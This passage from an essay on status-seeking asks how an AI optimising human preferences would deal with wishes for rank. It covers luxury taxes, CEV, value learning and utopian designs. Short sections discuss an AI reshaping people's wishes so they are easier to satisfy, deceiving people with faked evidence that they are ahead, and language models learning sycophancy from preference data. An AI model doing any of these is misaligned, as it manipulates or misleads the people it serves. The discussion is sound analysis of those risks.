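The difference affects how we should judge a contest. Suppose a rich man gains 5 units of welfare by moving ahead of a poor man. If the contest were zero-sum, the poor man would lose 5. A utilitarian would be indifferent, because the total would stay the same. A prioritarian would object, because losses to the poor man count for more. But if the poor man loses only 1, the utilitarian should approve, and so should a prioritarian who gives his losses double weight, since 5 is more than 2. If the poor man loses 10, both should object. Someone who gives absolute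 priority to the worst off would object even to the loss of 1.

One could reply that the total amount of status is fixed, so one person can gain it only if someone else loses it. Drissen allows that this may be true of status in the abstract, but thinks that people always have status through something else, such as a job or a house, which has other effects on them and on others. She is right about welfare, though nobody can move up a ranking without someone else moving down. Not every such contest is "win-lose" either, since both neighbours lost in the display game.

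### Taxes on status goods

People who disagree about whether rank is good for anyone might still agree on a tax to discourage such contests. If everyone who wants an impressive house has to settle for a slightly smaller one, the largest house in the street will probably still be the largest. People who care about rank would lose little of it, and the money they would have spent on extra rooms could be used for something else.

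Robert Frank favours a tax on each household's total spending, with higher rates for those who spend more. He thinks the last dollars of the biggest spenders are the most likely to go on luxuries that put pressure on other people to spend more. Taxing total spending also avoids having to decide which goods are luxuries. The United States tried to single out luxuries in 1990 with a 10 percent tax on expensive cars, boats, aircraft, jewellery and furs, but repealed part of it three years later.

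Kim (2022) doubts this in *Is luxury tax justifiable?*, because a good can be unnecessary without being part of a contest for status. Heffetz's surveys give Frank some support, but how visible goods are to others explained only part of the pattern in what richer households buy. A tax on big spenders would therefore also fall on many things that nobody buys for status.

Kim raises other objections, mainly to taxes on particular luxuries. Expensive goods are often better than cheap ones, and the rich pay to develop things that everybody later uses, such as indoor toilets and personal computers. When ordinary families copy the rich, they may simply have learned that a product is useful. If a luxury is taxed, people who want to stand out may switch to an equally wasteful kind of display. A tax on expensive private schools might also reduce learning along with competition, and make the schools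 harder for middle-income parents to afford. The point about new products seems stronger for computers than for very large houses, which don't obviously lead to anything others can use.

Kim thinks the best argument for a luxury tax is that it could express public disapproval of showing off. Wealth ranks everyone on a single scale, so if esteem depends mainly on wealth, one person can rise only if another falls. People would have more esteem overall if they could earn it in different ways, which is close to Freiman's point about self-respect. But Kim warns that the tax might not convey this disapproval.

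*Diamonds Are a Government's Best Friend* (Ng 1987) proposed that a tax on goods people value for their price would leave the buyers no worse off. Suppose a man wants to give his wife a diamond that costs $100,000. Without a tax, he can buy one of ten carats. With a 100% tax, the same money buys only five carats, and the government collects $50,000. If all he cares about is giving her a diamond that cost $100,000, he has lost nothing he values. He might feel this way even about a gift that nobody else will ever see, so he need not be showing off.

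Kim doubts that people value anything for its price. Suppose a Porsche costs $50,000 in Europe but $100,000 in America because of a tax, and a stamp on the car proves that the owner has paid it. If Americans valued the car for its price, they would not want to import one without the tax. Kim expects that they would be eager to, and that others would pity or ridicule anyone who boasted about the stamp. The wife might likewise wish that her husband had bought a ten-carat diamond somewhere without the tax. The government could hide the tax, but Kim objects that citizens of a democracy should be able to know and discuss the reasons for what they pay.

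These are guesses about what buyers would do, and a buyer who wants to look rich might not behave as Kim expects. If the stamp is hard to forge, it proves that the owner could afford $100,000, which an untaxed Porsche does not. People already pay for labels with no practical use, such as the Indonesian bank's platinum card, though its customers may have valued it because few people could qualify for it, not because it was expensive. To test Ng's idea, a shop could offer customers two watches at the same price and tell them that half the price of the plainer one was tax. Ng's idea would hold for watches if customers liked both equally.

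## What an optimiser would do with preferences for rank

A tax on status goods can reduce the resources people put into competing for status, but somebody still has to lose. The optimiser we imagined at the start could give everyone a ten-carat diamond, a Porsche and singing lessons, but it couldn't make every soprano the best-paid in the world.

### Why the total stays the same

Suppose Ann, Bill and Carol care only about rank, and each gets 10 units of satisfaction multiplied by the share of the others who rank below them. The leader gets 10, the person in second place gets 5 because one of the two others ranks below them, and the person in last place gets 0. The total is 15 whoever leads. If each had wanted a warm house worth 10 units instead, the AI could have raised the total to 30 by building three houses.

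The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. As long as all three feel the same way about each place, the total can't change, because somebody has to fill each place. This holds even if last place is agony and second place is almost as good as first. The AI could make them take turns, giving each an average of 5.

It could also use time dilation to shorten the time people spend in the lower ranks. Suppose that each year the two people who are not in first place travel on a spaceship so fast that only four months pass on board. Over three years, each person would experience twelve months at the top, four in the middle and four at the bottom, and would average 7 instead of 5. However, the person in first place might not enjoy outranking two people who are so far away.

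It is hard to say how many people care mainly about rank. One attempt to show that some people want status above all relied on the memoirs of two Hollywood figures, the actor George Hamilton and the producer Robert Evans, on the grounds that only people with enough money and fame to do as they please reveal what humans want. But people who become celebrities probably wanted attention more than most already, and fame may change what they want, for example by making them long for privacy. The income surveys are better evidence, and most of them suggest that people care about more than rank, which would leave an optimiser many other preferences to satisfy.

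### Changing the wish or faking its object

People who seek status may really want something else, such as affection or safety, which an AI could give them directly. This would work for anyone who wants status only as a means, but not for someone who would always choose a little more status over anything he could get by using the status he has.

The AI could try to cure him of this, but many people who want an AI to serve human goals also think it shouldn't rewrite those goals to make its work easier. If it may remove a wish for rank because not everyone can have it satisfied, we need a rule for which other wishes it may remove. Harsanyi's version of preference laundering is less drastic, because the AI would leave the envious man as he is and only decline to help him.

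An AI might change people's wishes even if nobody asked it to. Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* explains that an AI whose goal is to give its programmer whatever he wants has a motive to make him want something it can easily supply. We can't solve this by forbidding the AI to modify him, because even talking to him modifies him. If we forbid only certain kinds of modification, the AI has a reason to look for others. Wishes for rank make the problem worse, since the AI can't satisfy them all without changing them. We might welcome the result, since many religions have also tried to talk people out of caring about rank, but the same motive would lead the AI to talk people out of wanting anything that is hard to supply.

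Instead, the AI could leave the wish unchanged and make each person feel she has satisfied it, like the opera manager who tells each singer in private that she is the best paid. One objection is that if conscious experience is a kind of computation, an AI can't remove the competitive part of someone's values without changing the computation, and therefore both the experience and the values. To keep them the same, the AI would have to put each person in a simulated world where she appears to be ahead.

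This objection doesn't rule out the AI supplying the feeling. Callas's brain could do the same things whether the contracts she had seen were real or forged, so her experience could be exactly the same. The desire theorist has a better objection, which is that Callas wanted to be ahead and isn't.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, in 2004. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that converge, rather than on what people say they want. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he stresses that the AI should combine the reflective equilibria of the whole human species, not take on the programmers' own values. A person's reflective equilibrium is the values they would still hold after thinking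 through all the arguments and resolving any conflicts among those values.

Knowing more seems unlikely to remove the wish for rank, though some people expect it to disappear under these conditions. Ann would learn that only one person can come first, but marathon runners already know this and many still care where they place.

Becoming more like the person she wishes to be might help Ann, because many envious people wish they weren't envious. But if Byrnes is right, Ann decides which of her desires to call her own partly by picturing how they look to others, and people tend to admire those who don't seem to want admiration. So Ann may wish to be free of status-seeking for much the same reason she once wanted a showy car. Her extrapolated self may give up the car and compete to be more modest than others instead.

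The requirement that wishes converge is more promising. Ann's wish to outrank Bill conflicts with his wish to outrank her, so an AI that acts only on shared wishes would not decide which of them ranks higher. But CEV might still stop the waste by acting on a wish they share, such as a wish that neither of them had to buy a showy car.

People who already have high status would have the most to lose, and whoever builds the AI may need their help. One suggested compromise is to keep the existing order wherever people want rank and satisfy everyone's other wishes as fully as possible. Ann would then get 10 for ever just because she was ahead when the AI started. Taking turns seems fairer, and the total for Ann, Bill and Carol would be 15 either way.

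Roger Dearnaley doubts that CEV is clear enough to rely on. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he points out that we can't be sure the extrapolation would converge, or that it would always reach the same result. He adds that Yudkowsky apparently considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. The wish for rank is a good example of Dearnaley's worry, because whether Ann outgrows her rivalry with Bill may depend on whether she first reads philosophy or first hears what Bill has just bought.

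### Equal shares of the universe

An AI could divide the universe's resources equally and arrange each share as its owner likes, instead of merging everyone's wishes. Many of today's rich would gain from this, even though they would no longer have more than others. We can work out which of them would gain by using the earlier formula for satisfaction, log *y* − *γ* log *x*, in which *γ* measures how much other people's income matters.

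Suppose the AI makes the average income 100 times higher and then gives everyone the same. A man who now earns *r* times the average would earn 100/*r* times as much as before, while others would on average earn 100 times as much. He gains if

log(100/*r*) > *γ* log 100,

which means that *r* must be less than 100 to the power 1 − *γ*. If *γ* is 0.3, the limit is about 25. A man with 20 times the average income should welcome the change, and a man with 50 times should oppose it. If *γ* were 1, nobody with an above-average income would gain, however rich the world became. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *γ* for hundredfold increases in income.

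Owning a share would not give Callas what she wanted, because her wish was partly about what other sopranos got. But owners could trade parts of their shares for rank. Suppose Ann would give up 8 percent of her share to rank above Bill, and he would accept second place in return for 5 percent of it. If she gives him 6 percent, both are better off. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), Robert Frank argued that something like this already happens inside firms. The most productive workers tend to earn less than they contribute and the least productive tend to earn more, as if the first group were paying the second to stay below them.

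If Ann and Bill care equally about rank and about everything else, no payment for deference will suit them both. Even if Bill agrees to defer to Ann for a fee, she may find that she wanted him to do it without being paid.

### Private utopias

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* suggests using people's extrapolated wishes to build each of them a separate utopia. Friends could presumably choose to share one. Supporters of private utopias often defend them as a minimum that we could fall back on if we found nothing better, and that would be far preferable to extinction.

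People could divide the resources by bargaining twice. In the first round, each person bargains as if other people's lives were already as that person would like them to be. Suppose Ann's satisfaction is her comfort plus 5 if she ranks above Bill. In the first round she counts the 5 whatever happens, so it can't affect what she asks for, and she and Bill bargain only over comfort. The result becomes the fallback for a second round, in which they use their real preferences. Ann can still get ahead of Bill in the second round, but only if she offers him enough in return that he agrees.

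This prevents Ann's envy from reducing Bill's comfort. It can't make both of their first-round assumptions true, since at most one of them can be ahead. It also gives people a reason to lie. If Bill exaggerates how much he would hate second place, Ann may pay him more to accept it. An AI that could read minds would remove this problem, though people might also deceive themselves.

Private utopias would need rules to stop their owners from harming each other. A critic of *The ELYSIUM Proposal* argues that such rules won't protect anyone from an AI that wants to hurt them and is cleverer than the people who wrote the rules. The danger can come from an owner who means no harm. In the critic's example, it is important to Bob that an ethical AI built his utopia. If he also believes that an ethical being would punish sinners, he is in effect asking for an AI that wants to punish them. Similarly,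 an owner who would never attack a rival might insist on having earned his place at the top of a real contest, which other people would have to lose.

Rank is a more basic problem for private utopias, because people spend so much of their lives comparing themselves with others and seeking their respect. A man living alone in a perfect world would have no rivals, but he would also have nobody to admire him, so his utopia would have to include other people. If no existing person wanted to live below him, the AI would have to create people who did.

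### Created inferiors

Suppose the AI creates eight people who rank below Ann, Bill and Carol. Each of the original three now has ten others to compare with. The leader ranks above all ten and gets 10, the second ranks above nine and gets 9, and the third ranks above eight and gets 8, so their total rises from 15 to 27. Similarly, giving every human 24 servants would put all humans in the top 4 percent of the population.

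However, if the eight underlings feel the same way about rank, they get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, which adds up to 28. All eleven together get 55, an average of 5, as before.

| | Original three | Underlings | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 15 | none | 15 | 5 |
| Eight underlings, not counted | 27 | ignored | 27 | 9 |
| Eight underlings, counted | 27 | 28 | 55 | 5 |

An optimiser that maximises total satisfaction would create the underlings even if it counted theirs, because the total would rise from 15 to 55. But that depends on where we set zero on the satisfaction scale. If first place were worth 5, last place −5 and the places between were evenly spaced, the total would always be 0, however many people there were. Creating underlings would then leave the total unchanged, although Ann, Bill and Carol's combined satisfaction would rise from 0 to 12.

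The AI might avoid this by designing underlings who like being at the bottom. Dearnaley compares an aligned AI to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants diners to eat it. He argues that an aligned AI would care about people's well-being and not its own, and would refuse rights if offered them. He thinks people who understood this would give moral weight only to beings that evolved and to uploaded copies of them. On that basis, we should ignore the underlings and accept the 27.

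But Dearnaley's argument is about which attitude would serve humans best in evolutionary terms, and he says explicitly that he is not making a claim about what is morally right. If an underling suffers when Ann humiliates it, it suffers no less because evolution didn't produce it. An AI that could build underlings with no feelings would avoid the moral problem, but Ann might then feel that outranking them was no achievement.

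Underlings who do have feelings, but whom the AI has designed to admire Ann, are not much better. Their admiration is worth little because they could not have withheld it. It might please some people for a while, but it won't help anyone who wants to beat a particular rival. For example, Bill Russell wanted to earn more than Wilt Chamberlain, and an extra thousand badly paid basketball players would not have helped him do that.

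A wish for real inferiors could be dangerous in someone who controlled a very capable AI. An owner who wants to be far above other people has a reason to keep them poor, even when making them rich would cost almost nothing. Some people expect the owner to share the AI's benefits because one percent of an enormous fortune would be enough to make everyone else comfortable, but this assumes the owner has no such wish. Other people would probably be better off if mannequins were enough to satisfy an owner who did.

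### When morality is part of the contest

People's moral beliefs may not lead them to reject the uglier ways of satisfying a wish for rank. In *The Status Game* (2021), the journalist Will Storr says he thinks people display morality to win status, and that doing right in private feels good because they imagine an audience approving. He doesn't think this is bad, since it leads billionaires to pay for libraries. But it means that people will come to see whatever their group rewards as moral, and groups have rewarded very different things.

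Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most living kidney donors give to a relative or friend, who will almost certainly know who the donor is.

If Storr is broadly right, CEV faces a problem, because it works best for people who suspect they may be wrong about morality and want to find out. Moral philosophers are often like this, but many other people would rather have fewer doubts. If they ask an AI to make them more moral, they may want it to make them surer of what their friends already believe. An AI that did as they asked could make cruel beliefs permanent, and some people who worry about this are more afraid of it than of an AI that kills everyone.

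One reply is that philosophers also compete for status, among people who admire doubt. On this view, people's underlying values are largely genetic and include some concern for others, while the morality they profess is mostly strategy. An AI should therefore serve the values that best explain people's behaviour rather than the ones they profess.

This is reassuring only if the underlying values are better than the professed ones. Concern for others has often been too weak to stop people from committing atrocities. If Anderson and colleagues are right that the desire for status is fundamental, it is one of the underlying values, and an AI that looks deeper will find more of it. Dale and Saad think that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as it could prevent one.

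The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested a different approach in a summary of his work for Google DeepMind (2020). He argued that because people disagree about values, we should look for principles that treat them fairly and that most of them can support anyway. This suits rank better than a search for the correct values does, because Ann and Bill will never agree that Ann should come first, but they might agree on the rules for competing.

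### One simple wish with many objects

Yudkowsky and others hold that human values are complex. According to *Complexity of value*, no short description of a good world would be adequate, so an AI that had to act well without observing humans any further would need a great deal of information about what to aim for.

Someone who is cold, hungry and hunted by leopards has goals that are easy to describe. On one view, human values seem complex only because rich societies have largely met these simple needs, and what people pursue afterwards comes mostly from noise and historical accident. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to optimise the world for human values, because they would mostly be optimising it for the results of noise and accident.

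Others reply that once people are warm and fed, they mostly want status, a desire as basic as hunger and as easy to describe. On this view, tennis, computer games and scientific citations are just ways to get it. The Google DeepMind simulation of buyers in Los Angeles fits this reply quite well, because the most expensive status good differed from run to run. But status can't explain all the variety in what people want, because tastes in food and sex vary too, and many of them do little for anyone's standing.

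If status were nearly all that remained, an AI's goal would be easy to write down but impossible to achieve for everyone. The AI might also treat the things people use to gain status as interchangeable. It might reason that Clara, our opera-loving lawyer, wanted status, and that orchids would provide it more cheaply than an opera house. But if she first went to the opera for status and now loves the music for its own sake, replacing it with orchids would take away something she really values, even though she came to value it by accident.

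### Learning values from choices

Engineers can have an AI infer what people value from their choices, rather than writing down a goal themselves. In one form of this, called inverse reinforcement learning, the AI observes someone's behaviour and looks for a goal that would make that behaviour sensible.

Status can easily mislead such a learner. Suppose it watches Ann and Bill each pay 3 for a showy car. If it assumes that people value cars for what they are, it will conclude that each car is worth at least 3 to its owner. So it gives cars to the next pair of neighbours and estimates that it has created at least 6 units of satisfaction. But the neighbours are tied at 0, just as they would have been without the cars. The AI could keep building better cars for everyone, and its estimate could rise each year while nobody became happier.

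It can also confuse rivalry with malice. Stuart Russell pointed out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that pride and envy can affect a person's choices in the same way that malice does. In a simplified version of his argument, *a* is Ann's own well-being, *b* is Bill's and *k* is how much she cares about the gap between them. Her satisfaction is

*a* + *k*(*a* − *b*) = (1 + *k*)*a* − *kb*.

Bill's well-being therefore counts against her. If *k* is 0.25, she would give up one unit of her own well-being to make Bill lose more than five. A sadist who never compares himself with anyone, but values each unit of Bill's misery at a fifth of a unit of his own well-being, would do the same. Someone who saw only these choices couldn't tell the two apart.

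A learner could more easily distinguish Ann's preference for rank from sadism if she cared only about who was ahead, not about the size of the gap. Once she was ahead, further harm to Bill would do nothing for her, whereas a sadist would still welcome it. The learner could therefore look for choices that hurt a rival without changing the order.

More generally, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make by observing their behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. If Clara renews her season ticket out of habit, for example, the learner may infer that she wants another year of opera. The learner has to start with assumptions about how people go wrong.

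With better data, such as the results of the Indonesian bank's experiment, a learner could estimate the value of the word "Platinum" separately from that of the airport lounge. But it would still have to find out whether customers wanted admiration, rank or a nicer colour.

Companies that train chatbots often ask people directly which of two answers they prefer. Status can still affect these choices when no neighbours are watching, because an answer can itself make people feel respected. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A model trained on such choices can learn to give people approval directly, rather than through a status good such as a car.

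### Looking for more than preferences

Some researchers think AI should not be built around preferences at all. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from passing preferences and account for how people's choices depend on the society around them. Such a model could record that Ann bought her car because Bill was about to buy one, and that she would rather have lived in a street where nobody bought one.

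Building such a model requires finding out what people's lasting values are. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman tried one method in 2024. A chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and then what they would pay attention to in making a good choice. Participants also judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. About 89 percent felt the process had represented them well.

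This is encouraging if the aim is a set of values that people can accept, but the method may not reveal what motivates them. Someone who wants to beat her neighbour is unlikely to tell a chatbot so, and even less likely to describe the wish as wisdom. Bottan and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked people directly about looking rich. Interviews might therefore leave rank out of the model because people are embarrassed to mention it, even though nobody decided that it should count for nothing. Leaving it out may be harmless if people only want to be superior. But they may be equally ashamed to admit that others look down on them, and an AI should have that information.

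A very capable AI might not need to ask people what they value. Spencer Greenberg, interviewing Edelman on Clearer Thinking in 2024, described intrinsic values as psychological facts that we could in theory discover by analysing someone's brain. That may be right for honesty or a love of music. But if Byrnes is right that the brain has no concept of status and just finds approval rewarding, the analysis might not show whether Clara values the opera or the approval. It might show a love of opera that approval has strengthened for twenty years, and we would still have to decide whether that counts as valuing opera or valuing approval.

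Instead of CEV, Dearnaley proposes defining human values with the help of evolutionary psychology, which he hopes will explain what people value, why, and when they are likely to be wrong. Mistakes should be most common in situations unlike those in which humans evolved. If Hanson is right that rich societies make everyone feel high-status, that feeling would be an example of such a mistake.

However, this approach would probably make the desire for status more secure, since evolutionary psychologists regard it as a standard part of human nature. It also needs a clear account of what counts as a mistake. If a desire is mistaken whenever it no longer helps people leave descendants, then a woman who has no children because she loves her career is mistaken about her own values. So is anyone who uses contraception to have sex for pleasure, and few people would want an AI to correct either of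 them.

Dearnaley's proposal also conflicts with the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad consider. Dearnaley treats an evolutionary explanation of a moral intuition as a reason to include the intuition in the definition of human values, while someone making a debunking argument may treat it as a reason to distrust the intuition. Better evidence about how the desire for status evolved wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides could accept all of it.

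Dearnaley argues that evolved human moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, ranking some clearly and leaving others unranked. These intuitions count firmly against killing everyone and in favour of fairness, but they are compatible with many different goals for an AI. Most people would probably condemn a world in which one person humiliates everyone else. Their intuitions give much less guidance on whether Ann or Bill should have the better car, so an AI that followed them would have to leave that to Ann and Bill.

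## Utopian designs and the competition for status

An AI could let Ann and Bill compete over who has the better car but give each of them a matter duplicator, a science-fiction machine that copies any object for free. When a showy car cost 3, both neighbours bought one and each ended at −3. With duplicators the car is free and Bill can quickly copy Ann's, so they tie at 0. This leaves them as well off as if neither had wanted to outdo the other.

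### What people would compete for if goods were free

However, a car that anyone can copy doesn't put anyone ahead, so Ann has a reason to look for something the duplicator can't supply, such as seafront land. The machine could copy a Fabergé egg atom for atom, but the copy wouldn't be the egg that the czar gave his wife, and the owner of the original would need records to prove which one it was. A fashion designer could keep a new pattern scarce by showing it only to a few favoured customers. Whether the duplicator makes Ann and Bill better off depends on what they give up in their next contest for status.

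In *A world without work?*, the economist Vincenzo Alfano and the philosopher Pietro Maffettone argue that people would compete for each other's time if everyone had an "all you can want machine" that made any good, and most services, at no cost. Prada sneakers that now sell for €870 would no longer impress anyone. But anything that takes up another person's time would still be scarce, because a day would still have only 24 hours. People who wanted to show off would ask for hand-made shirts and human waiters, so other people would still have jobs. Some shirtmakers already offer to embroider a customer's initials on machine-made shirts, which makes them look hand-made.

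Since the machine would supply nearly everything else, people would mostly have to trade their own time for each other's. A popular singer might get ten hours of gardening for an hour of singing. But every hour that one person receives has to come from someone else, so people can't on average receive more than they give. If they hire each other only to look important, they are competing through display again, and now they spend hours of their lives on it.

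Alfano and Maffettone are more hopeful about this work. Nobody would need a wage to eat, so workers could be choosy about their jobs, and some might find purpose in giving other people what they want, even if that is status. They concede that their argument would fail if the machine could copy human beings. A robot that passed for human might weaken it almost as much, because customers could no longer be sure they were paying for a person's time.

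### Rank in a solved world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a "solved world", where AI has gone well and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He thinks that even there, not everyone would have everything they wanted. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he imagines two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add another 20 metres, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. Bostrom thinks this kind of rivalry helps explain why people still work so much. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his wealthy descendants would need to work only 15 hours a week. Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps 25 percent less than they did then. They have used most of the gains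 from higher productivity to buy more, including luxuries meant to outdo the neighbours.

In a solved world the billionaires might still want longer yachts, but Bostrom points out that they couldn't get them by working, because AIs would do every job better and more cheaply. He makes exceptions for jobs in which customers specifically want a human. His examples in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) are priests, prostitutes and politicians. Alfano and Maffettone think the wish for status would make such exceptions very common.

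In April 2026, Imas gave an economic argument for expecting many such jobs. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2 percent today. As food became cheaper and people became richer, they spent more of their money on other things. Imas expects AI to make most manufactured goods cheaper too, and people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes services such as teaching, nursing and hospitality, where the human being is part of what the customer pays for. Starbucks could have automated most of its coffee-making years ago. It tried cutting staff and adding machines, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

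Imas doesn't claim that workers will keep their present share of the economy's income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the demand for human involvement probably won't keep that share high, because many other goods may also stay scarce. A billionaire who wants the longest yacht, for example, needs steel and a deep harbour, and may not care whether a person or a robot did the welding. So even if rank stays scarce, that may not give most people anything to sell.

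Others argued in 2026 that "post-scarcity" is misleading, because space, energy, health, security and status will never be abundant. These are scarce in different ways. Ann's good health doesn't make Bill ill, and once both are healthy they only need to stay that way. Space and energy are limited, but Ann can have plenty of both without Bill noticing until they start to run out. Status is the only one that Ann can't gain unless someone else falls behind, however plentiful resources are. Some people replied that a modest place in the world is no great loss, since for most of history people got their sense of importance from family, friends and neighbours.

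The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom gives too little weight to rivalry. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he points out that a population of people or AIs that keeps reproducing will grow exponentially, while the space it can reach will grow much more slowly, even if it spreads at almost the speed of light. Eventually, anyone who wants to turn a mountain into candy will find that ten thousand superintelligences want to use it for something else. Schwitzgebel doesn't assume that they will fight, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But they would compete for the mountain even if none of them cared about rank, so distributing status better wouldn't solve this problem.

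### Smaller communities

If rank stays scarce, designers of a utopia can still change whom people compare themselves with. Robin Dunbar used the brain sizes of other primates to predict that humans would form groups of about 150. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky doesn't take the number literally, but he thinks we live in a much larger world than our brains evolved to handle. Few of us will ever meet Angelina Jolie, but we see so many rich and beautiful people in the media that they seem to make up a large part of the world. He thinks we should be slow to redesign human emotions, so it makes sense to consider changing people's surroundings. In a community the size of a hunter-gatherer band, more people could be the best at something important.

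Yudkowsky wants these specialities to be "natural", meaning they would exist even without a crowd of people looking for something to excel at. Newton could specialise in physics, but the field is now too large for anyone to master, so physicists have a good reason to choose one branch. People would play tennis with a football mainly so that somebody could be the best at it. If a band of 50 people has 20 natural specialities, up to 20 people, or 40 percent, can be the best at something. If a world of eight billion people has 20,000 specialities, at most one person in 400,000 can.

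But smaller groups also have people at the bottom. If a village of 150 splits into three bands of 50, each speciality gains two first places and two last places. People who care about the share of others they outrank, as Ann, Bill and Carol did, will on average be no happier. The split helps only if the new winners gain more than the new losers lose, and the University of California pay study suggests they gain less, since only the lower paid reacted. In a band with many specialities, the worst hunter may be the best singer, but someone who is bad at most things can't go unnoticed in a group that small.

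Comparisons may also hurt more in a small group, as they seem to have for Luttmer's respondents who often saw their neighbours. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described extraordinarily competitive academic stars who saw the whole world as other high-achieving academics and "assorted debris". People in a small band with internet access could also still compare themselves with celebrities such as Angelina Jolie. To prevent this, the designers would have to cut them off from most of human culture.

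The best argument for small communities may be that their members can influence whoever leads them, rather than that more people can come first. Yudkowsky points out that members of a hunter-gatherer band could argue with the chief in person, or leave if that failed, whereas most employees of a large company can't find out who made the rules they work under. A person of low rank is probably better off when the leader has to listen to their complaints.

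### Many separate rankings

People could instead stay in a large society and compete over more things. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) predicts that markets will encourage this, based on an economic model of how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good changes. Markets tend to break up the worst status hierarchies into competing ones, and to turn the most damaging contests into contests for prestige, which do more good. For example, if a golf club is the only place in town that makes its members feel important, someone can make money by opening a sailing club. According to the paper, governments often prop up monopoly hierarchies, such as when a king has the sole right to create dukes and nobody can compete with him.

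The model describes what suppliers will offer, but customers may not accept those offerings as substitutes. For example, new universities open all the time, and people still want to go to Harvard.

In *At least you're likable*, a 2026 reply to Imas, Willemyns also expects status to divide into many fields. Junior academics don't much envy hedge fund managers, because the two groups compete for different things. The internet let people with niche interests, such as marble racing or flags, find each other, and AI could make it worthwhile to serve even smaller groups. But Willemyns warns that more fields needn't mean more winners in each. The best fountain pen reviewer may have nearly the whole audience, leaving almost none for the tenth-best.

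Suppose a single field of 100,000 people admires its top 1,000. If it splits into 1,000 fields of 100 people, and each admires only its best member, 99,000 people still go unadmired, though the new arrangement may suit a wider range of talents.

A more serious objection is that people can't choose which rankings they care about. Bill may become the best marble racer in the country and still mind that his brother earns three times as much. Willemyns borrows the French thinker René Girard's idea that we compete most obsessively with those close to us, such as colleagues and siblings. If Girard was right, the academic can ignore the financier, but Bill can't stop comparing himself with his brother by taking up a hobby. Willemyns also concedes that some kinds of status, such as wealth and to some extent fame, carry over from one field to another.

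People's concerns change over the years, though, and a boy who hasn't yet decided what matters to him has more freedom than Bill. New fields may therefore do more for the next generation than for adults who already know whom they want to beat. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen people early success in an unfamiliar pursuit and seeing whether they come to care less about their incomes.

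### Harmless tokens

Another approach lets people compete on one main scale but makes the competition less wasteful. The blogger Scott Alexander describes such a system in *Raikoth*, set in a country he invented, after a reader asked why its rich nomads didn't show off by building ever larger yurts. Everyone there wears a necklace of coloured beads. Some beads are simply useful, such as one that shows strangers whether the wearer likes to chat. After a few decades, when going without a necklace has become unthinkable, the ruling priests add beads that only they can grant.

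One bead shows which of three ranges the wearer's income falls in: under $200,000 a year, $200,000 to $2 million, or more than that. Other beads record gifts to charity, with an opal for $1,000 and perhaps a diamond for $1 million. A woman who makes $20 million a year has the same income bead as someone who makes a tenth as much. To show that she makes more, she has to give money away, and ten diamonds will prove that she had at least $10 million. She no longer needs a platinum watch to show her wealth. If she buys a superyacht and has only one diamond, people will think she is selfish.

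A donation to charity is as credible a signal of wealth as an expensive watch, but the money goes to other people. If two neighbours, Ann and Bill, each donate 3 instead of spending it on a car, each still ends up 3 worse off with neither ahead in status, but other people receive the 6. Ann and Bill would still be better off if neither had competed.

One reader said she would refuse to wear beads, because what was in her head was nobody's business, and would lie if anyone forced her to wear them. She also expected rich people to compete at living simply in the wilderness, using the most expensive hand-made equipment. Another doubted that designers could make beads matter to people who preferred to compete over social connections or physical strength. Countersignalling theory gives another reason for doubt, because the most famous donors might leave their diamonds at home to show that they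 didn't need them. Alexander suggested that the law might have to make donors wear their beads, so that nobody would leave them off for fear of seeming to brag, but that compulsion would make the tokens less harmless than they first seemed.

Other readers asked what the charities did, and why a well-run country still had poor people to help. Alexander answered that donors in effect pay extra taxes, which the government spends on things like basic incomes and scientific research. So the beads are a better idea for a rich country that still has urgent uses for money than for a world of duplicators, where giving money would help almost nobody.

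### Status for useful work

A society can also reward people with status for their work, which may require nothing more than applause. This sometimes motivates people, as public comment scores seem to have motivated the leading members of Hacker News. Willemyns gives many examples of people adapting to whatever their society rewards. At Versailles under Louis XIV, French nobles spent their careers mastering etiquette and flattery because their status depended on closeness to the king.

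But someone has to measure usefulness, and people will then work to score well on that measure. The Soviet Union celebrated "Stakhanovites", workers who far exceeded their quotas, named after Alexei Stakhanov, a miner who set a record for cutting coal in 1935. Other men propped up the tunnel roof behind him, but he got the credit for the whole haul. Willemyns discusses a fictional case, the *Black Mirror* episode "Nosedive", in which people rate every encounter from one to five stars and the ratings determine their place in society. The ratings are a reward for being good company, but they make everyone sickly sweet and very boring.

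A perfect measure of merit might be even worse for those at the bottom. Michael Young coined the word "meritocracy" in a 1958 satire. According to Willemyns, Young feared that rewarding talented working-class people for leaving their communities would deprive those communities of their leaders and their dignity. People with low status today can blame bad luck or an unfair system. In a perfect meritocracy they could blame only bad luck in the talents they were born with, and their neighbours might not accept that excuse.

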